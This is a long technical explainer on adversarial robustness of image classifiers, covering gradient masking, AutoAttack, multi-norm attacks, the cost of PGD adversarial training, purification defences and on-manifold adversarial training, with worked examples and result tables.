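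The pattern holds for newer networks. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Its robust accuracy was 73.5% under the weakest of the standard attacks they tried and 70.7% under their strongest combination. The gap was wider on datasets with more classes, about five points on CIFAR-100 and six on Tiny ImageNet. Their new algorithm mainly saved time. It reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 70.7% in 23 minutes, while an existing targeted attack took 165 minutes.

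### Gradient masking

Many other defences have failed against new attack algorithms within the same budget, usually because of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two were PGD adversarial training and a close relative.

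The seven defences masked their gradients in different ways, and each way has a countermeasure:

- Some use an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real network forwards, then replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some change the image or network at random on every run, so that any single gradient is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
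- Some pass the image through a very long computation, such as a loop that tries to clean it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit along the way. The attacker approximates the loop, or searches over a different set of variables that avoids it.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 80% with it. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than PGD training achieves alone, because the encoding had forced the designers to train the network against a weak attack. A defender therefore needs a strong attack to train with, but doesn't need to know the attacker's algorithm.

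Large output scores can also cause masking. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a score of 2 and the other class a score of 0. The probability of the true class is 88%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the remaining 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the remaining probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In single precision, that rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

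Athalye and colleagues suggest five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without the weights do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show neither of the first two signs. FGSM left 56.1% of images correctly classified, more than multi-step PGD did, and every transfer attack was weaker than its white-box version. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some masked defences show none of the five signs, although researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

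PGD training can cause gradient masking too. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network on gradient-based attacks in the L1 (sum of absolute changes), L2 and L∞ norms. The network appeared to resist all three, but it classified only 52% of digits correctly when they added attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned to resist L∞ perturbations in a way that hid its weakness to the other two.

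### AutoAttack's four parts

A single PGD score can be too high if the attacker chose a poor step size, if the loss has no useful gradient, or if gradient methods in general miss the network's weaknesses. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to handle all three problems without tuning. It runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly.

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far.
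2. Targeted Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, checks the network's output scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

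The DLR loss addresses the problem of large scores. Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the true class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the true class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a developer cannot flatten this loss by rescaling the outputs. The targeted form puts the chosen wrong class in place of z_other and uses a slightly different denominator.

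Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks that had no random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows robust accuracy for PGD training and for the defences of Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
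|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, roughly as expected from the first-order argument. On the defence by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack barely works, while the DLR attack succeeds on every image. In the MNIST row, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, beat the gradient methods by two points, a small exception to the claim that attackers without gradients are weaker.

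### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

AutoAttack remains popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a paper from July 2026, uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse. But an AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on true robustness. In 2021, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the white-box attacks on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which is one of the warning signs that a score overstates robustness. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

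This was a very simple adaptive attack. The leaderboard's maintainers ask outside researchers to contribute more adaptive attacks, and its software flags AutoAttack scores that look unreliable. The maintainers also exclude defences that have zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop, because no standard test works well on them.

Athalye and colleagues recommend that designers finish the defence before they devise the adaptive attack, and devise the attack again if they later change the defence. They also recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 50% could together reduce it to zero if they succeed on different images.

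### A larger budget or a different norm

The objection is much stronger when the attacker makes a change that training did not cover. The simplest example is a larger budget. Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better at budgets below the one used in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. Training with a very large ε doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, every image can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

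Changing the norm changes which perturbations the attacker can make. An L1 budget of 12, for example, lets the attacker turn four pixels of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white, which an L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Training a model against one of these budgets is weak evidence that it will resist attacks under the other.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that resistance to attacks bounded in one norm can even require weakness to attacks bounded in another. Their example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

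An L∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 hardly changes the strong feature but makes all the weak features lean toward the wrong class, so their sum indicates the correct class only about 2% of the time. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature completely but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature to resist the L∞ attacker and the weak features to resist the L1 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh showed that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for such data can do better than always giving the same answer. Real images are far more complicated, so the trade-off need not be this severe for them.

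*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) measured the effect of changing the attack norm on ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for L∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy across several norms was 12.3 points lower than under L∞ alone, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks lowered accuracy the most. (The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.) These figures are rough because Talluri used several budgets for each norm, with L∞ budgets as high as 0.3, so some of the drop may come from larger budgets rather than the change of norm.

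### Training on several kinds of alteration

A defender who expects several kinds of alteration can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh ran an attack of each kind on every image, then trained either on the result with the highest loss or on all the results. With three norms and seven steps per attack, one epoch of CIFAR-10 would take 1.05 million attack gradients, compared with 350,000 for a single norm. The networks trained on the highest-loss result usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for a single kind of attack.

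More recent work scores such networks by union accuracy, the share of images they classify correctly under attacks in every norm on the list. This can't exceed their accuracy under the most damaging of those attacks. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy so far for CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, the larger being 8/255 for L∞, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

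Defended networks do much worse against a wider range of alterations. Dai and colleagues tested 16 of them on nine types of attack, including colour shifts, small spatial distortions and JPEG-like changes, at 20 strengths each. The networks performed decently on average, but every one did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. This is a demanding test, since the worst of 180 attacks is likely to use one of the highest strengths. Attackers can also combine alterations. Tramèr and Boneh found that faint noise together with a small rotation and shift did more damage than either alone, even to networks they had trained on both.

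## What must the defender change, and what does it cost?

PGD adversarial training changes only a classifier's weights. The trained network still classifies an image in one forward pass, which takes no longer than in an undefended network of the same design. However, training takes longer, and the network usually loses some clean accuracy.

### Access to the model

The defender needs the weights, both to compute the attacks and to update the model. Training also requires labelled images and enough computing time for a full run or a fine-tune. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, point out that adversarial training assumes that whoever uses a model also built it. They cite a count in which 2,200 of 16,167 machine-learning projects on GitHub in 2016 reused one of five popular pretrained networks.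 Someone who can only send images to another company's classifier cannot adversarially train it. The protection also applies only to one set of weights, so a developer who switches to a new network has to repeat the adversarial training.

Starting from a pretrained network saves some of the work. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) started its main ImageNet runs from DINOv3, a family of vision models pretrained without labels, and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used web captions in place of class labels. A text encoder turned each caption into a vector, and training pulled the image's vector towards it while the attack pushed the two apart.

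*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) retrains even less. It freezes the body of an already robust network and fine-tunes a new final stage, which compares the image's features with a typical example of each class. On ImageNet, this raised one model's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6% using 10,000 training images, not counting the earlier adversarial training of the frozen body. The new stage computes its typical examples partly from the other images in the same batch, and it masks gradients, as Wang acknowledges. Wang therefore designed a special attack to test it, so the scores aren't comparable with those on public leaderboards.

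### Why small networks fail

PGD training needs a larger network than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a series of MNIST networks, each twice as wide as the last. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a final hidden layer. It could learn the digits from unaltered images, but when they trained it on PGD examples with ε = 0.3, it gave the same answer for every digit.

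For a network this small, giving the same output for every image may be the best available solution. If it assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. A network that classifies the digits will have a higher loss than that if an attacker can make it confidently wrong often enough. To get a lower loss, it must correctly classify nearly everything within ε of each training image, which requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the training images alone.

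On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a narrow network with one ten times as wide. With ordinary training, the extra width raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2%. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. So with PGD training, the extra width helped mainly on unaltered images, where adversarial training had lowered the narrow network's accuracy by 13 points.

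### More data, most of it generated

A bigger network can also memorise its training set more easily. Huang and colleagues consider adding training images from a diffusion model the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

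Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of data, with different shares of generated images. With only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine images from a pool of 50 million generated ones for every real photograph, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Leaving out the real photographs made almost no difference (94.4% and 73.6%).

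The diffusion model learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so these gains required no new photographs. But the defender must train or obtain that model, then train the classifier for much longer. Wu and colleagues' best network trained for 10,000 epochs. At 50,000 images per epoch, that is 500 million adversarial examples with ten attack steps each. At the speed they report, the run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

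Huang and colleagues found a second use for the diffusion model. They add a little noise to a training image, feed it to the frozen diffusion model and record the activations at an intermediate layer. The classifier processes the adversarial version of the same image. An extra loss term trains the classifier so that its own activations, after passing through a small trainable converter, point in the same direction as the diffusion model's. The developer discards the converter and the diffusion model after training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

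The method improved both kinds of accuracy in every main comparison. The table shows results without and with the extra term, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Data and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
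| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.9% → 74.5% | 49.4% → 51.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the benefit is much smaller once the developer has millions of generated images. On ImageNet it shrinks less, perhaps because 4 million images is few for a data set with 1,000 classes. Exposure to noise does not explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% they got with no extra term.

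### The highest robust accuracies so far

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The model is a WideResNet-94-16 with about 366 million weights, and its developers added 300 million generated images to the training data. Mądry and colleagues' network, with about an eighth as many weights and no extra data, has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard.

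Wu and colleagues report a higher figure that does not appear on the leaderboard. Their ViT-L/2, a transformer with roughly 300 million weights, reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack, using 50 million generated images. A version with about a third as many weights, trained for a fifth as long, reached 71.3% under AutoAttack. Either making the network larger or training the small one three times as long added only about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from combining the larger network with five times the training.

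The 75.0% figure may still fall if somebody designs an attack specifically for that network. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each model as its "best known" robust accuracy. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but 73.1% under an attack that replaces one of the model's unusual components with a smooth approximation. The ViT-L/2 has no such component, so a large drop would be surprising.

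On ImageNet, the standard L∞ budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. The highest published robust accuracy at this budget is 71.0%, from a model that Wang and colleagues trained with the AdvXL method. The model has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion captioned images. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench, a Swin-L transformer with an added component, has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy.

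AdvXL makes training on this scale practical by using less computation for most of it. The developer first trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one attack step each, then fine-tunes briefly on full-size images with three steps. In tests on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by about three-quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The fine-tuning is essential, since robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.5% with it and 39.3% without it.

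### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. Its baselines include the best ordinary model on public leaderboards, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust model came out, and one with the same architecture as the robust model.

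Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model available shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. But the ordinary model may be more accurate partly because it has a better architecture, so comparing models with the same architecture gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 of the 186 models and used a similar architecture for another 94. The last column below includes only exact matches, with their number in brackets.

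| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points (30) |

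The eight-point gap means three times as many mistakes, even with no attacker involved. An ordinary network that gets 96% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right makes 400 mistakes, while a network that gets 88% right makes 1,200.

The matched figures are still approximate because the baselines come from published papers and code collections, not from training each pair of models the same way. For a WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 96.0%, whereas RobustBench's own ordinary model of that type scores 94.8%. Many robust models were also trained on generated or other extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which could make the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. The 98 CIFAR-10 models also include four with high clean accuracy but robust accuracy below 2% on RobustBench.

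Newer models do better than these averages. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model. RobustBench's top entry trails the leaderboard's ordinary network by only 1.1 points, but it needed ten times as many weights and 300 million generated images. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower, and the ten most robust models are still 21 points behind the best ordinary one.

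Researchers dispute whether some loss of clean accuracy is inevitable, but a developer can influence its size. When Wu and colleagues reduced β, the weight that TRADES puts on robustness, from 6 to 2 for a transformer trained with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.2%, and robust accuracy also rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%. A developer can also run a robust and an ordinary network side by side and combine their outputs. One such pair on RobustBench has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy, but every image has to go through both networks.

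### Cleaning the image instead

A defender who can't retrain the classifier can try to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Because the generator is trained only on unaltered images, its outputs should not contain adversarial noise.

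For each incoming image x, the defence looks for the closest image that the generator G can produce. It starts from a random latent code z and adjusts z by gradient descent for 200 steps to reduce the squared difference between G(z) and x. It runs this search from ten random codes and passes the closest image it finds to the classifier in place of x.

The defender doesn't change the classifier's weights, and needs neither labels nor a perturbation budget to train the generator. But each image now takes 2,000 gradient steps, and each step runs the generator forwards and backwards. The number of steps is also hard to choose, because the generator's output matches the image poorly after too few and begins to reproduce the adversarial noise after too many. Samangouei and colleagues concede that choosing this number may be difficult without knowledge of the attack, which weakens their claim that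 the defence works against any attack.

In Defense-GAN's original white-box tests on MNIST, one classifier with 99.7% clean accuracy scored 14.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack without the defence and 98.9% with it. But the 200-step search masks gradients, and attackers found ways around the masking. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55% in 2018. Vaishnavi and colleagues report that a later attack, which searches the generator's latent codes, succeeded 97% of the time, and that such defences have not proved very effective on more complex images.

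Diffusion models have since replaced the GAN in this role. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise before classification. This also leaves the classifier unchanged, but the diffusion model must run many times per image. Huang and colleagues report that the randomness these methods rely on has proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks. RobustBench's rules exclude such defences, so they have no leaderboard scores to compare with those of adversarially trained networks.

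A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. It adds noise to the image, tries to restore it once for each possible class, and picks the class whose restoration is closest to the original. Huang and colleagues credit this approach with some adversarial robustness, but the computation it requires grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes even a full test impractical.

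### Adversarial training in front of a fixed classifier

Vaishnavi and colleagues combine image cleaning with adversarial training. They place an autoencoder G, a network that reconstructs its input image, in front of a frozen classifier F. PGD searches for the perturbation δ that most raises the loss of F(G(x + δ)), and training updates only G. The attack used in training therefore takes the defence into account. Earlier autoencoder defences lacked this training, and adaptive attacks broke two of them with success rates of 99% to 100%.

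At inference, the method adds one pass through the autoencoder. One autoencoder can also protect several classifiers if the developer switches between them during training. The table compares sharing an autoencoder with separate PGD training for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack is 20-step PGD through the whole system, with ten random starts.

| Classifier | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust | Shared autoencoder: clean | Shared autoencoder: robust |
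|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5% | 45.9% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.0% | 39.7% | 78.2% | 42.9% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.5% | 36.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |

The smallest classifier gains most and ends up almost level with the ResNet, probably because the autoencoder supplies the capacity that a small network lacks for PGD training. The autoencoder's output supports this explanation. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained it only to help the classifiers answer correctly, people could not recognise the digits it reconstructed. It had apparently learned to turn images into patterns that suited those particular classifiers.

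This limits how well the defence transfers to other classifiers. On MNIST, a classifier that was not used to train the autoencoder got only 28.8% of unaltered digits right when placed behind it. Penalising reconstructions that differ from the original image raised that to 98.1%, with 85.3% accuracy under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the same penalty gave a new classifier 49.7% robust accuracy but cut its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, the protection did not transfer to new classifiers at all. So for photographs, the defender does not have to change the classifier's weights but still needs access to them, because training the autoencoder requires the classifier's gradients.

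## How are perturbations kept close to real data?

PGD adversarial training limits how much each pixel can change, but the altered image might not resemble real data. On-manifold adversarial training tries to avoid this by altering a generator's latent code instead of the pixels.

### The data manifold

A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Only a tiny fraction are pictures of a handwritten 5. A few properties, such as slant and stroke thickness, account for most of the differences between these pictures, and changing one of these properties gradually turns one 5 into another. The 5s therefore form something like a continuous surface, with far fewer than 784 dimensions. This surface is the class manifold of the 5s, and the class manifolds together make up the data manifold.

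Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs or handwriting, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built FONTS, a data set with a known manifold, for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image: two for position, two for shear, and one each for scale and rotation.

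They attacked classifiers of these letters with ordinary PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they searched over the six numbers for the closest image on the manifold, and it was almost always the unaltered original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the L2 size of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat surface through 50 similar images.

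The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random perturbation in 784 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any 50-dimensional manifold. On average, only 50/784 of its squared length, about 6%, lies along the manifold, so its distance from the manifold is about 97% of its size. Random perturbations therefore leave the manifold too, but they rarely fool a classifier.

A better test is to check which part of the perturbation changes the classifier's output. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) splits PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In its examples, the perpendicular part alone is almost enough to change the classifier's answer. The part along the manifold barely affects the output scores, although it is the part a person can make sense of. In one case, it starts to close up a 6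 to make a 0.

One explanation is that a well-trained classifier has almost no loss anywhere on the manifold. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues give a short proof of this, which assumes the loss is exactly constant on the manifold near the image.

Another explanation is that the classifier's off-manifold behaviour depends largely on its random initialization. Suppose all the training data lie in a linear subspace. Each gradient update to a first-layer unit's weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that such training can leave a large gradient perpendicular to the data, and that this gradient is larger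 when the subspace has fewer dimensions. A large gradient makes an adversarial example likely but doesn't guarantee one.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in newer vision-language models, which represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. On average, the vectors of adversarial images were farther from those of randomly chosen clean images than the vectors of the original images were. The paper uses this difference to detect attacks. Its manifold consists of the model's own vectors, though, so the result doesn't directly confirm what happens in pixel space.

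### Attacking the code instead of the pixels

Stutz and colleagues train a VAE-GAN so that they can move along a manifold they don't know exactly. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code of ten numbers, and its decoder, G, rebuilds the image from the code. As in a GAN, another network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so most of their entries lie between −2 and 2.

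With the encoder and decoder finished and frozen, the developer's program does the following for each training image it attacks.

1. Encode the image x as a code z.
2. Pick a random shift ζ, with every entry between −η and η.
3. Decode z + ζ into an image, run the classifier on it, and compute the loss with the original label.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to ζ, working backwards through the classifier and then the decoder.
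5. Change ζ to raise the loss, then project it by clipping any entry that exceeds η. With a learned decoder, also clip z + ζ to the range from −2 to 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 40 times in all.
7. Decode the final code and train the classifier on the resulting image.

Stutz and colleagues set η to 0.3 and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, instead of taking fixed steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. They left half the images in each batch unperturbed.

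The two training objectives look almost the same:

PGD: min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the size of δ is at most ε.

On-manifold adversarial training solves min_θ E [ max_ζ L(θ, G(z + ζ), y) ], where z is the code for x and the size of ζ is at most η.

For a 28 by 28 image, they differ as follows.

| | PGD training | On-manifold training |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the attack can change | 784 pixel values | 10 code entries |
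| Limit on the change | ε for each pixel value | η for each code entry |
| Path of the attack gradient | Classifier | Classifier and decoder |
| Result of a zero perturbation | The original image | The decoder's copy of it |

PGD training caps the loss on the original images, but on-manifold training caps only the loss on their reconstructions, because a learned decoder reproduces each image only approximately (last row). Keeping real images in the batch makes up for this.

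The decoder affects the attack mainly in step 4. By the chain rule,

∇_ζ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL,

where J is a table of derivatives with one column for each code entry. Each column records how the pixels change as that entry increases, so the columns are directions along the manifold. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes whatever part of the pixel gradient is perpendicular to them. Ordinary PGD gets most of its effect from that part.

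### An example on a circle

Suppose that images have only two pixels, that all real images lie on a circle of radius 1, and that the decoder turns a single number z into the image (cos z, sin z). The code z = 0 gives the image (1, 0). Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−5, 1) everywhere near this image, so the loss rises steeply as the first pixel falls and gently as the second rises.

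With an input budget of 0.3 per pixel, PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second until the image reaches (0.7, 0.3). That point is √0.58, or about 0.76, from the centre, so it lies well inside the circle and doesn't correspond to a real image. The loss has risen by 1.8.

The latent attack can change only z. At z = 0, the decoder's derivative is (0, 1), because a small increase in z changes the second pixel and hardly affects the first. The gradient with respect to z is therefore 0 × (−5) + 1 × 1 = 1, and the steep slope along the first pixel contributes nothing. With a latent budget of 0.3, the attack raises z to 0.3 and produces (0.955, 0.296), which is on the circle. This raises the loss by only 0.52. Stutz and colleagues likewise found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

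The pixel change that a latent budget allows depends on the decoder. With η = 1, the attack could reach (0.54, 0.84), which changes the second pixel by 0.84. A different decoder, (cos 10z, sin 10z), describes the same circle, but it lets an attack with a budget of 0.3 reach (−0.99, 0.14), almost the opposite side. A developer who replaces the generator must therefore choose η again.

### Keeping the true label

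Moving along the manifold can change what the image shows. Suppose points on the circle are 5s up to an angle of 0.2 and 6s beyond it. The altered image at 0.3 is a 6, so training the classifier to output "5" would teach it a mistake.

Stutz and colleagues rule out such cases by definition. An altered image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y if the classifier's answer is not y, but

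p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Here p is the true distribution of images and labels, so the condition requires the original label to remain the most probable one for the altered image. The same condition makes sense for input-space attacks. If every image of one class has the value 0 and every image of the other has the value 0.1, a perturbation of 0.1 turns an image of the first class into an image of the second. No classifier can resist that change, and under this definition none should. Stutz and colleagues use the definition to dispute a well-known theoretical argument that robustness must reduce accuracy, because the attacker in that argument may change true labels.

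A developer can't check the condition directly because nobody knows p. The practical remedy is to train a separate encoder and decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, however the attack shifts the code. How well this works depends on the quality of the decoder, and some of the images that Stutz and colleagues produced for FONTS were misshapen letters.

They also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes. Even with η reduced to 0.1, the altered images crossed class boundaries too often, and classifiers trained on them did slightly worse on clean images than classifiers with ordinary training.

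More powerful generators don't solve the problem. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make adversarial images by steering it towards the region where two classes meet. In plots of a ResNet-50 classifier's features, these images form clusters between the true class and the target class. The plots can't show whether the true label has changed, because the features come from the classifier under attack. However, training labels are least certain for images made near a class boundary.

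### What the defender must build

On-manifold training needs everything that PGD training needs except a pixel budget, and it adds several requirements:

- A generator that is good enough for the data. Stutz and colleagues' VAE-GANs coped well with letters and digits, less well with the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and poorly with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where most of the altered faces were unrealistic. They also had to tune the training of some digits' generators separately.
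- A way to find the code for each training image. A VAE-GAN has an encoder for this. A plain GAN does not, so the developer must search for each code by gradient descent, as Defense-GAN does. The generator stays frozen, so the developer can compute the codes once and store them.
- A latent budget, chosen for that generator and small enough to preserve the label.
- One generator per class, or some other way of preserving labels. That means ten generators for digits but 1,000 for ImageNet.

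A defender may be able to use a pretrained generator instead of training one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes adversarial images by changing the codes of a pretrained diffusion VAE, the autoencoder that some diffusion models use to compress images. A defender could use the same encoder and decoder, but they are not specific to one class, so the defender would have to rely on a small perturbation budget to preserve the label.

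### Known transformations in place of a generator

Sometimes a developer already knows some changes that leave the label alone. A slightly rotated 5 is still a 5. Stutz and colleagues use such changes in what they call adversarial transformation training:

min_θ E [ max_t L(θ, T(x; t), y) ], where the size of t is at most η.

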